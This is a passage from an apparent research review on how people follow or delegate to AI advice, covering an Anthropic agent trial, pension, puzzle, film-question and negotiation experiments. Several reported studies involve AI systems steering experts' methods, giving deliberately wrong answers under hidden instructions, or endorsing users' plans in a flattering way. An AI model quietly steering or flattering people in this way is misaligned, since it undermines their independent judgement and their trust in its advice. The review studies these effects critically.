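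Analysts who had a view beforehand seem to have been less influenced by the agent. If the agent disagreed with half of their stated preferences, as a coin flip would on average, these analysts ended up agreeing with it about 77% of the time (the average of 94% and 60%). The rate for all decisions was 86%, so it must have been above 86% when analysts had not stated a preference.

### From the method to the recommendation

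A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured rolling the programme out or discontinuing it. The direct effect was much smaller here. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended the rollout when the agent favoured it, and 36% did when the agent favoured discontinuing the programme.

In the main analysis, which adjusts for some characteristics of the participants, the effect was 17 points with *p* = 0.069. If the agent's lean had made no difference, an effect at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news article, reports that the unadjusted analysis gave *p* = 0.037, below the cut-off, and that both tests were one-sided, so they counted only effects in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double both figures. With about 25 analysts in each randomised group, 17 points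 amounts to about four people, so the trial was too small to settle whether the agent's lean mattered.

The effect may have been smaller because analysts had less left to decide. By this stage they had an estimate of how much the programme raised productivity and, according to OBOZ.UA, a threshold for success, a rise of 3–4%. An analyst whose estimate was well above the threshold had a strong reason to recommend the rollout whatever the agent favoured.

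The estimate itself depended on the four earlier decisions, however. Suppose that one set of methods put the gain at 5% and another put it at 2%. An agent that persuaded an analyst to use the second set would have pushed her towards discontinuing the programme before either of them mentioned a recommendation. (These figures are invented.)

Herdagdelen and colleagues looked for this indirect route. Among analysts who recommended either rolling the programme out or discontinuing it, always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. Using only the agent's randomly assigned leans on the analytical decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations. The analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect. But it fits with the high agreement on method and suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the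 analysis behind it.

The researchers also tested whether the agent's lean made analysts more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points (*p* = 0.110), which leaves open whether analysts would follow an agent against their own estimates.

A manager who received the report instead of the cooperative would have formal authority over the programme. If she asked whether a human had made the final recommendation, the analyst could truthfully say yes, but she would learn more by asking who had chosen to use yield per hectare.

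### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half (52%, according to Mediafax) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

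Repeating an argument doesn't prove that someone handed over the decision, since a student who repeats a good argument from a textbook may well have understood it. The low number of mentions is also ambiguous, because people who have to explain why they chose a method tend to talk about the method.

OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation their own about as much as it influenced those who rated the agent as having the leading role. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. An employer who asked analysts how far they had relied on the agent would therefore have learned little about its influence. Turner reaches the same conclusion, and recommends instructing an AI assistant to make analytical choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

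The analysts may have had good reason to rely on the agent. Mediafax reports that 11 more analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 had less experience on average and chose their own group, so the comparison can't show that the agent caused the difference, and they can't serve as a no-advice group for the influence effect.

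### How far the result applies

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leans to measure their effect. An agent in everyday use may lean less strongly or present both options evenly, and analysts might then follow it less. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*, which relays a report by Al Jazeera, lists this among the limitations that Anthropic acknowledges, along with the trial covering only one task. Usage logs of coding agents cover a much wider range of work, but nobody has randomised the advice in them.

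The fictional setting could also matter. The analysts had no history with the cooperative and no private information about its members. Someone who had spent ten years advising those farms might have had firmer views on whether to measure yield by the hectare.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered the four effects they planned to estimate, but only after the first participants had started. Researchers register their plans so that they can't choose an analysis because they like its result. Late registration is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points. It is more of a concern for the effect on the final recommendation, which meets the cut-off in some analyses but not others.

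Anthropic was also studying its own product, and all three researchers worked at the company or in its fellows programme. The finding that experts absorb an agent's arbitrary preferences isn't obviously good publicity, but the evidence would be stronger if outsiders repeated the study with another company's agent.

Most importantly, the trial can't distinguish analysts who found the agent's case convincing from those who went along with it without being convinced. TecnoAndroid rightly objects that following a persuasive and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy, and Herdagdelen and colleagues also leave the question open. The 72 points combine advice-taking and delegation in unknown proportions, and separating them requires differently designed tests.

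For some purposes, it doesn't matter how often people follow advice through persuasion and how often through habit. Suppose ten research teams evaluate similar programmes with agents that all favour the same method. If the teams followed their agents as often as the analysts in the trial did, eight or nine would use that method. A minister who read the ten reports might mistake this for a consensus among independent experts. OBOZ.UA raises the same concern about research teams whose models share preferences.

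### When the choice is a matter of degree

Researchers can also randomise advice about amounts. In the pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. All belonged to workplace pension plans in which employees choose the investments and bear the risk, so the task resembled a decision they already faced. Their bonus depended on how their portfolios performed.

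After choosing a first portfolio, each participant saw one of two recommendations. The researchers had produced both in spring 2024 by giving the same table of products to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo returned an aggressive portfolio concentrated in riskier products, and GPT-4o returned a more conservative and diversified one. Participants knew that an AI system had produced the recommendation but not which model. Half of those shown each recommendation also saw a short written rationale, which made four groups of 100.

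To reduce each portfolio to a single number, the researchers drew a line between the two recommended portfolios, with the conservative one at 0 and the aggressive one at 1, and placed every participant's final portfolio along it. The measure of influence is then

pass-through = average final position after aggressive advice − average final position after conservative advice

If everyone adopted the recommendation in full, the averages would be 1 and 0 and the pass-through would be 100%. If everyone ignored it, the two groups would have the same average, apart from chance, and the pass-through would be zero. If the averages were 0.62 and 0.25, the pass-through would be 37%, which is roughly what the researchers found. They could rule out zero and 100%, and the estimate barely changed when they adjusted for first portfolios and personal characteristics.

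Unlike the weight of advice, the pass-through doesn't count second thoughts as an effect of the advice. Both groups had a second look at their portfolios, so any tendency to take more risk on reflection would raise both averages and cancel out.

First portfolios are still useful because they show how individual participants responded, not just the average. After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolio. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested adjustment. The other 19% may have ignored the advice, or considered it and rejected it. The rationale made no detectable difference to the pass-through, so participants seem to have responded mainly to the numbers.

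The pass-through of 37% is about half the analysts' 72 points, but the two figures are hard to compare. Everyone in the pension experiment committed to a portfolio before seeing the advice, and could then move part of the way towards it. The analysts had to pick one of two options, often without having taken a side beforehand, and their agent could present arguments for its recommendation while they worked. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

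Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommended one on every count revised as much as the others, but less of their revision went towards the AI's portfolio. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, and asked about them only after the decision. A participant might have thought well of her portfolio because she had just decided to keep most of it.

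The recommendations changed how much risk people took. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with higher expected returns, more volatility and fewer products. On these and similar measures, between 28% and 40% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into final portfolios. There was no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return above that of a safe investment per unit of risk. A pension provider that chose between these two recommendations would therefore partly determine how much risk its customers took, even if every customer made the final allocation herself.

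## What makes people follow advice more or less

The analysts seem to have followed advice more closely than the pension savers did, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show why. To find out what matters, researchers change one thing at a time, such as whether people see the system's mistakes or earn money for being right.

### Seeing the system make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A benefits officer who noticed that a fraud model had mixed up two claimants might stop looking at its scores, even if the model still made fewer mistakes than she did.

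More recent work shows people following a chat assistant that is often wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this kind might say that a cup and saucer cost £11 together and that the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. Many people would say the saucer costs £1, but it costs 50p. Two thirds of the participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

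Participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, an influence effect of 39.5 points. That figure includes the almost half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they accepted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Among people who consulted the assistant, the influence effect was therefore at least 72 points, about the same as for the analysts.

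Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data don't show how much scrutiny people applied. Across three experiments, participants who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer gave that answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. But a participant might have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Some would also have given the tempting answer unaided, since people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

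In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. When they consulted the assistant, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). This suggests that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a general aversion to the assistant would have made them reject more of its right answers too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

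People can check an answer to a puzzle by doing the arithmetic, but a forecaster often can't check advice until the outcome is known. Before that, she may have little to judge it by except the system's past mistakes, and this may make algorithm aversion more likely.

### Aversion and appreciation

Logg and colleagues found that people give more weight to an estimate when they think an algorithm produced it. This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, but their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond to an algorithm after seeing it make some.

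Both reactions make sense if people are trying to judge how good the advice is. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) covered 129 datasets and 17,296 people, and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. Information suggesting the advice was good was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it. An "algorithm" label on a numerical question may be a sign of quality, and a visible mistake is a sign of the opposite. People can still misjudge how much these signs matter, and so reject an algorithm that is better than they are.

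What people think the task requires also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the answer to an individual. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. By this account, an officer might welcome a model's estimate of the hours a claimant worked but resent its opinion on whether the claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment.

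Whether people seem averse to algorithms or appreciative of them also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) argues from 440 results that resistance to AI changes quickly and is often an artefact of the research method. Only 67 of those results measured behaviour. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) reports from 327 studies that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but still value their performance.

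*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce people's aversion to algorithms and found that these methods reduced it modestly, with an average effect of 0.23.

### Judging advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates decision-makers, who have to accept or reject advice, from bystanders, who rate it without having to act on it. Decision-makers generally preferred advice from a human, but bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but they rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it.

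Decision-makers' preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. This may be why Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms even though their participants had to give a final answer. The participants guessed the weight of a stranger in a photograph, which had little bearing on their own lives.

People can also prefer one advisor without following it more. This happened in the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, where participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The AI advisor was GPT-5.5. The 572 people who took part included the human advisors.

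Participants rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisors, both by more than 0.9 standard deviations. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each average has a margin of error of about £4, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few pounds.

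The advisors gave people little reason to decide differently. When they suggested an amount, the AI averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90. The AI endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. People may think highly of an advisor who agrees with them, but following its advice then means doing what they already intended.

Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had. This could have hidden a difference in donations, but donations still did not differ when the analysis included only those who believed it.

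### Hard questions and wrong answers

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose questions that the model supplying the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time, so the results can't show how accurate AI advice usually is.

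In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication with 310 people, the figures were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, the researchers also scored the answers. When participants earned nothing for accuracy, they got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

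People who have no idea what colour the turtle is have nothing to weigh against the AI's answer. But they can't account for much of the fall in accuracy, because they were unlikely to answer correctly without the AI. On at least 18% of questions, access to the AI turned what would have been a right answer into a wrong one or a blank.

Capraro told IBM's news site, IBM Think, that this looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". He may be right, but participants didn't give an answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiments can't show how they combined its answer with their own ideas. The paper also argues that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But that depends on what participants knew, and they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong.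 People who had found chatbots reliable on other factual questions had some reason to trust this one.

Difficulty itself may increase reliance on AI. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021, cited by Cillo and colleagues) found that people rely more on algorithms than on social influence as a task becomes more difficult. The experiments with chat assistants loosely fit this pattern. Participants asked for advice on about 90% of the film questions when nothing was at stake, but opened the chat on only about 54% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which participants found easier. Asking was also easier in the film experiments, because participants could send the question to the AI without writing anything.

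Making a task harder by limiting the time had no such effect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, they solved 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. But they did not open the chat more often (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%) or follow its wrong answers more often (72.3% against 74.6%). Consulting an assistant also takes time, so a busy officer may be too rushed to ask for advice as well as to check it.

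### Expertise, confidence and withheld advice

Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave advice less weight than the public did. This could be because they knew more or because they thought they did. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation.

In a judge-advisor experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice from an AI. The AI advised some participants on every decision but showed others "No advice available" on two of the middle four, which the researchers picked at random. Participants knew beforehand which kind of AI they would have. The advice was always sound, and nobody learned whether their choices were right.

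The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of self-ratings (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI always gave advice, people who considered themselves skilled followed it about half as often as the others did. Withholding some advice raised the self-described skilled group's acceptance by 15 points. Acceptance fell by 5 points among everyone else, but that change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of participants' first choices did not predict how they responded when advice was withheld, so their belief in their skill seems to have mattered more than their actual skill.

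Self-rated experts who received advice every time also became less receptive. When their first choice was poor, their acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later, although the drop was only marginally significant. The AI had made no mistakes for them to see, so this would be a different problem from the one Dietvorst and colleagues described.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 points. Experts may also have tired of being advised to switch from one good option to an equally good one, which sometimes happened when the AI always gave advice. However, the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice afterwards.

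Ability seems to help people reject bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and the odds were about 3.5 times as high for each extra standard deviation of trust. Shaw and Nave measured these traits but did not assign them, so other differences between the participants could explain these results.

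### Advice on request, advice by default and explanations

Office software often shows recommendations automatically. The last two film experiments differed only in whether participants had to request the advice (843 people) or saw it automatically (853 people). When participants weren't paid for accuracy, AI advice cut the share of questions they declined to answer from 32% to 2% if they had to request it, and from 35% to 1% if it appeared automatically. The similarity isn't surprising, because those who had to request advice did so on 88% of questions. Showing advice automatically could matter much more where people seldom ask for it.

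The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, compared optional with compulsory use of an AI assistant in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It tested 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in August 2025. One group had no AI. A second could chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to message an assistant, but theirs had instructions to ask questions that encouraged reflection and not to give answers.

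BIT measured how much an irrelevant detail changed people's choices. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. The hotel booking was non-refundable and had cost half of them £300 and the other half £30. In another, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport, and either arrived on time or got stuck. The last scenario offered magazine subscriptions, sometimes including a "decoy", a poor offer that makes an expensive one look better. The table, calculated from BIT's regression results, shows the effect of each detail in percentage points.

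| Effect of the irrelevant detail | No AI | Optional AI | Compulsory AI | Compulsory AI that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the hotel after paying more for it | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Switching to the worse route after bad luck | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Giving up the cheap subscription when there is a decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Compulsory use had the largest effect in every row, but in the subscription scenario it made the bias worse, possibly because the assistant gave bad advice. In BIT's own tests, the assistant could correctly describe the decoy as a way of pushing people toward the expensive subscription and then recommend that subscription. People seem to have followed the assistant's advice whether it was good or bad.

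Many participants dropped out of the groups with AI, partly because the assistant was slow. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% when the assistant was optional, 70% when it was compulsory and 65% when it asked questions. BIT calculates that some results could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out.

Afterwards, everyone answered two similar questions without AI, and the groups did not differ significantly in bias. The assistant had changed people's answers but apparently had not taught them to recognise the trap.

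There is less evidence on whether explanations make people more likely to follow advice. The written rationale in the pension experiment made no detectable difference. In the donation experiment, the AI justified its recommendations more often than human advisors did, but it didn't have more effect on how much people gave. Shaw and Nave's assistant explained every answer, right or wrong, so their experiments can't show whether people would have followed answers without explanations less. The analysts did repeat their agent's arguments, but an argument about method may influence an expert more than a paragraph about a pension fund influences a saver.

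### Paying people to be accurate

In three of the film experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results for those with access to AI.

| Experiment | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment explained once (812 people in all) | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
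| Advice on request, reminder at every question (843) | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Advice by default, reminder at every question (853) | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Paying people for accuracy made them more accurate each time, and they asked for less advice when it was optional. Yet among people paid for accuracy in the experiment with reminders and optional advice, those without AI declined 41% of the questions, while those with AI declined only 8%. Under the payment rule, participants with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions and those without it lost about 3 cents, so both groups would have done better on average by leaving every question blank.

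The researchers predicted that payment would do less to make people admit ignorance when AI was available, but they found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Payment had a small effect and AI a large one, whether or not the other was present. It is unknown whether a judge or caseworker with much more at stake would respond more strongly.

### Which causes have replicated

The most consistent result is that people's accuracy rises and falls with the accuracy of the AI they consult. All three of Shaw and Nave's experiments found this, and the film experiments, which used different questions and a different model, also found that people did worse when the AI was wrong. In both sets of experiments, people made better use of the AI when they earned money for being right, although Shaw and Nave combined the money with feedback. The fall in "I don't know" answers is large and has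 appeared five times, but always with the same research team and the same six questions. Nobody has yet tested it with advice that is usually right.

Across a wide range of tasks, people give advice more weight when they see signs that it is good. Whether they see an AI as a better source than a human depends on the task, whether they have seen the AI fail and whether they have to act on its recommendation. An experiment that finds aversion to AI advice in medical decisions therefore doesn't contradict one that finds appreciation of it in numerical estimates.

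The evidence for the effect of withholding advice comes from one experiment and a pilot with 113 people, which had results in the same direction. The evidence for the effect of compulsory use comes from one experiment in which many participants dropped out, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the advice was good. An agency that required its officers to consult an assistant could expect it to influence their decisions more, but whether those decisions improved would depend on the quality of the advice.

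## Measuring delegation

When someone adopts an AI's answer after seeing it, she may have found it convincing or simply stopped thinking. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by asking her to choose who decides before she sees the answer. Suppose a benefits officer chooses, before each ruling, whether to decide the claim herself or let the model decide it. If she chooses the model, its ruling stands. She can't have evaluated the ruling because she hadn't seen it, so each time she chooses the model, she is delegating.

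An officer's delegation rate is the share of claims she explicitly hands over to the model. An officer who never presses the button to delegate but approves everything the model recommends therefore has a delegation rate of zero.

### All or nothing

Some experiments let people choose whether to delegate once, for a whole set of cases, and others let them choose case by case. The difference matters if people know which cases they find hard. Suppose half of a claims officer's cases are simple and half are complicated. She is right on 95% of the simple ones and 45% of the complicated ones, and the model is right on 80% of both. If she has to make one choice for all of them, she should delegate, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%. If she can choose case by case, she can keep the simple ones and reach 87.5%. The one-off choice would overstate her willingness to delegate, because she would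 hand over every case when she would prefer to hand over half.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people, 30 times each, "Do you want to answer this yourself, or let the AI answer for you?" The tasks were checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right and how confident they were in themselves.

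People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In the regression, rating the AI 10 points higher went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and 10 points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter most. But the two effects are fairly similar in size, as one would expect if people were comparing the AI's chances of being right with their own. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between participants could explain part of the pattern.

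After each result, participants adjusted their rating of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence) implies. They also carried their impressions from one task to the next. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a rating about 3 points higher at the start of the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. A person who knows little about a system has some reason to expect that if it does one task well, it will do others well. But because of it, a delegation rate can reflect experience with a different task. An officer who liked how an assistant drafted her letters might start out too willing to let it decide claims.

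The paper also counts accepting a visible suggestion, such as a line of code, as delegation. In this experiment, however, participants decided whether to delegate before they saw the AI's answer.

### Keeping a veto or a margin

A milder design lets the officer hand over a claim but cancel the model's ruling before it takes effect. She doesn't have to use this veto, so she should be at least as willing to delegate with it as without it. If she hands over 40% of her claims when the ruling is final and 70% when she can cancel it, the lack of a veto explains the difference of 30 percentage points.

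However, a veto again makes delegation hard to see. If she cancels two rulings out of 100, she may have read all 100 and agreed with 98, or she may have opened only those two and delegated the rest by letting them stand.

Researchers can also let people adjust the system's answer within a fixed limit. The best-known example is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores as percentiles. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points.

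In a further study, smaller limits worked nearly as well, even a limit of 2 points. With that limit, a person can change a forecast of 60 only to between 58 and 62, so the model still almost entirely determines the final forecast. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

These results show that people are much more willing to delegate if they can keep a little control, but not why. Participants may have wanted to correct the model's worst errors, or they may have disliked having no say. To separate these motives, researchers need to measure how much people value control beyond the better results they expect from it.

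### What people give up to keep control

One approach is to ask the officer for the smallest bonus that would persuade her to delegate. The researcher then draws a bonus at random. If it is at least as large as the amount she named, she delegates and receives the drawn bonus. Otherwise she decides the claim herself. Her answer affects whether she delegates but not the size of the bonus, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

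Suppose she earns £1 for each correct ruling and asks for 5p to delegate. If she thinks she is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, she expects delegating to earn her 10p more per claim. If she still asks for another 5p, deciding for herself is worth 15p to her. But if she thinks she is right 90% of the time and the model still 80%, she expects to lose 10p by delegating, so a price of 5p means she would give up 5p to avoid making the decision. To interpret her price, researchers need to know how accurate she thinks she and the model are.

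In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately report how likely each was to get it right. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 65% of the time.

Estimates like these can be wrong, and people may overrate their own chances. Bartling, Fehr and Herz avoided these problems in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Their participants could choose a project themselves or delegate the choice to someone else, and the researchers found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between the two. Later, each participant valued two lotteries with the same odds and payoffs as those two options, but with no decision to make. Most valued the "delegation" lottery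 more highly, so they must have been giving up money earlier to keep the decision.

In both experiments, people decided whether to delegate to another person, so the results don't show how much they would pay to keep a decision from an AI. But they show that a low delegation rate doesn't necessarily mean distrust. An officer could believe the model was better than she was and still prefer to rule on claims herself.

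### The same AI as advisor, coach and delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let the same people use one AI in three ways. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The colours were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could leave both sides better off, but players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Players earned a bonus based on how much they gained over the games.

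Each group played three nine-turn games, each with a different form of help, in random order. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions written for the game. On every turn, each player chose whether to use it, and the others couldn't tell.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Recommends an offer or a reply | Comments on the player's draft | Makes the offer or reply itself |
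| What the player can do then | Accept or change it | Revise the draft or keep it | Nothing |
| Offers made with AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Replies made with AI | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gains | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

The last row is measured against groups without AI, which achieved 53.7% of the largest total gain possible. (The remaining 21% of players said they would choose none of the three.)

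Only the delegate column measures delegation in the strict sense, because players gave up the turn before seeing the AI's move and couldn't take it back. They did this for about half of their offers but only a quarter of their replies, perhaps because it is easier to judge an offer than to think of one.

Players may have relied on the AI nearly as much in the advisor games as in the delegate games. Of those who asked the advisor for an offer, 71% submitted it without changes. If that is a share of offers, about 39% of all offers in the advisor games went out as the AI wrote them, compared with 49% in the delegate games. However, players with an advisor could have read the offer and liked it before submitting it.

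Players paid less attention to the coach, which commented only after they had drafted a move. About 30% of them changed an offer after its feedback. When replying to someone else's offer, they kept their original answer 96% of the time.

The gain from delegation is uncertain. The 8.4-point increase is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after a correction for testing three forms of help (adjusted *p* = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to play with or without AI. The estimate also looks too high. It implies that groups with a delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gain, even though the players let the AI make only half of their offers. In simulations where the AI played all three seats, it achieved only 59.5%.

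For individual players, access to a delegate raised gains by 2.8 points on average, from 17.9% of the group's maximum (*p* = 0.067, or 0.20 after correction). Zhu and colleagues divide this by the 65% of players who delegated at least one offer, which gives 4.3 points. That would be the benefit of delegating if access to a delegate didn't benefit players who never used one. But players who never delegated an offer did slightly better than those who did, at 21.8% against 20.1%. They may have benefited from better offers by other people's delegates, or may have been better players. The researchers acknowledge that the 4.3-point figure mixes the effect of a player's own delegation with the effect of other players' delegation.

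Zhu and colleagues attribute delegation's advantage to the lack of a "human filter". When players could edit or ignore the AI's suggestions, they often preferred smaller, more even trades. This filter can explain only part of the difference. Trades that began with AI help created almost as much value in the advisor games (3.20 per trade) as in the delegate games (3.29). Most of the gap came from offers that players wrote themselves, which created 2.68 per trade in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games.

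Players still preferred the advisor to the delegate by more than two to one. Some said they liked to stay in control, which would fit the experiments on the value of deciding. But the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI was better at the game than most people, and a player who didn't know this had a practical reason to check its offers. The researchers did not put a price on control, so they can't tell these motives apart.

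The time limit may also have affected how people used each form of help. The AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond. This left players with an advisor or coach less time to think about its response, while players who delegated had nothing left to do.

Zhu and colleagues suggest combining delegation with a veto, so the AI's offer goes out unless the player stops it in time. They haven't tested this, and they point out that players who felt they had to check every offer would lose much of the benefit.

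### Permission to advise and permission to act

People may want different things from an AI that advises them and an AI that acts for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this by separating an advisor's conclusions from its reasoning. 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors.

In one dilemma, someone has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Suppose a participant's answers show that she puts caring for others above achievement. One advisor recommends the party because going would show that she cares. Another recommends it because going would strengthen her reputation. The last appeals to her values but recommends staying at home, the opposite of what those values seem to favour, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means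 not overextending herself.

When participants were asked which advisor they would consult, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but reached the opposite conclusion, 31% to the one that matched them on both, and 29% to the one that matched only their conclusion. They may have wanted to hear a different view from someone who cared about the same things. However, the researchers inferred participants' conclusions from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would do, so some may have chosen the advisor with the supposedly opposite conclusion because they agreed with it.

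Participants then considered new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to an apology, without seeing what the advisors would do. They no longer preferred the dissenting advisor, and they didn't clearly favor any other. More people also wanted no AI at all. On the same six tasks, participants rejected every advisor 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act for them. The figure was 27% for drafting messages they could edit, but those tasks were different.

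All of these choices were hypothetical, so participants didn't risk losing time or a friend. Even so, the rise from 12% to 38% suggests that researchers shouldn't use people's willingness to consult an AI as a measure of their willingness to delegate to it.

### How people give instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that whether people delegate with precise or vague instructions affects how honest they are. In the first study, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to report the rolls themselves and the rest to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

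| How participants made their reports | Share who were fully honest |
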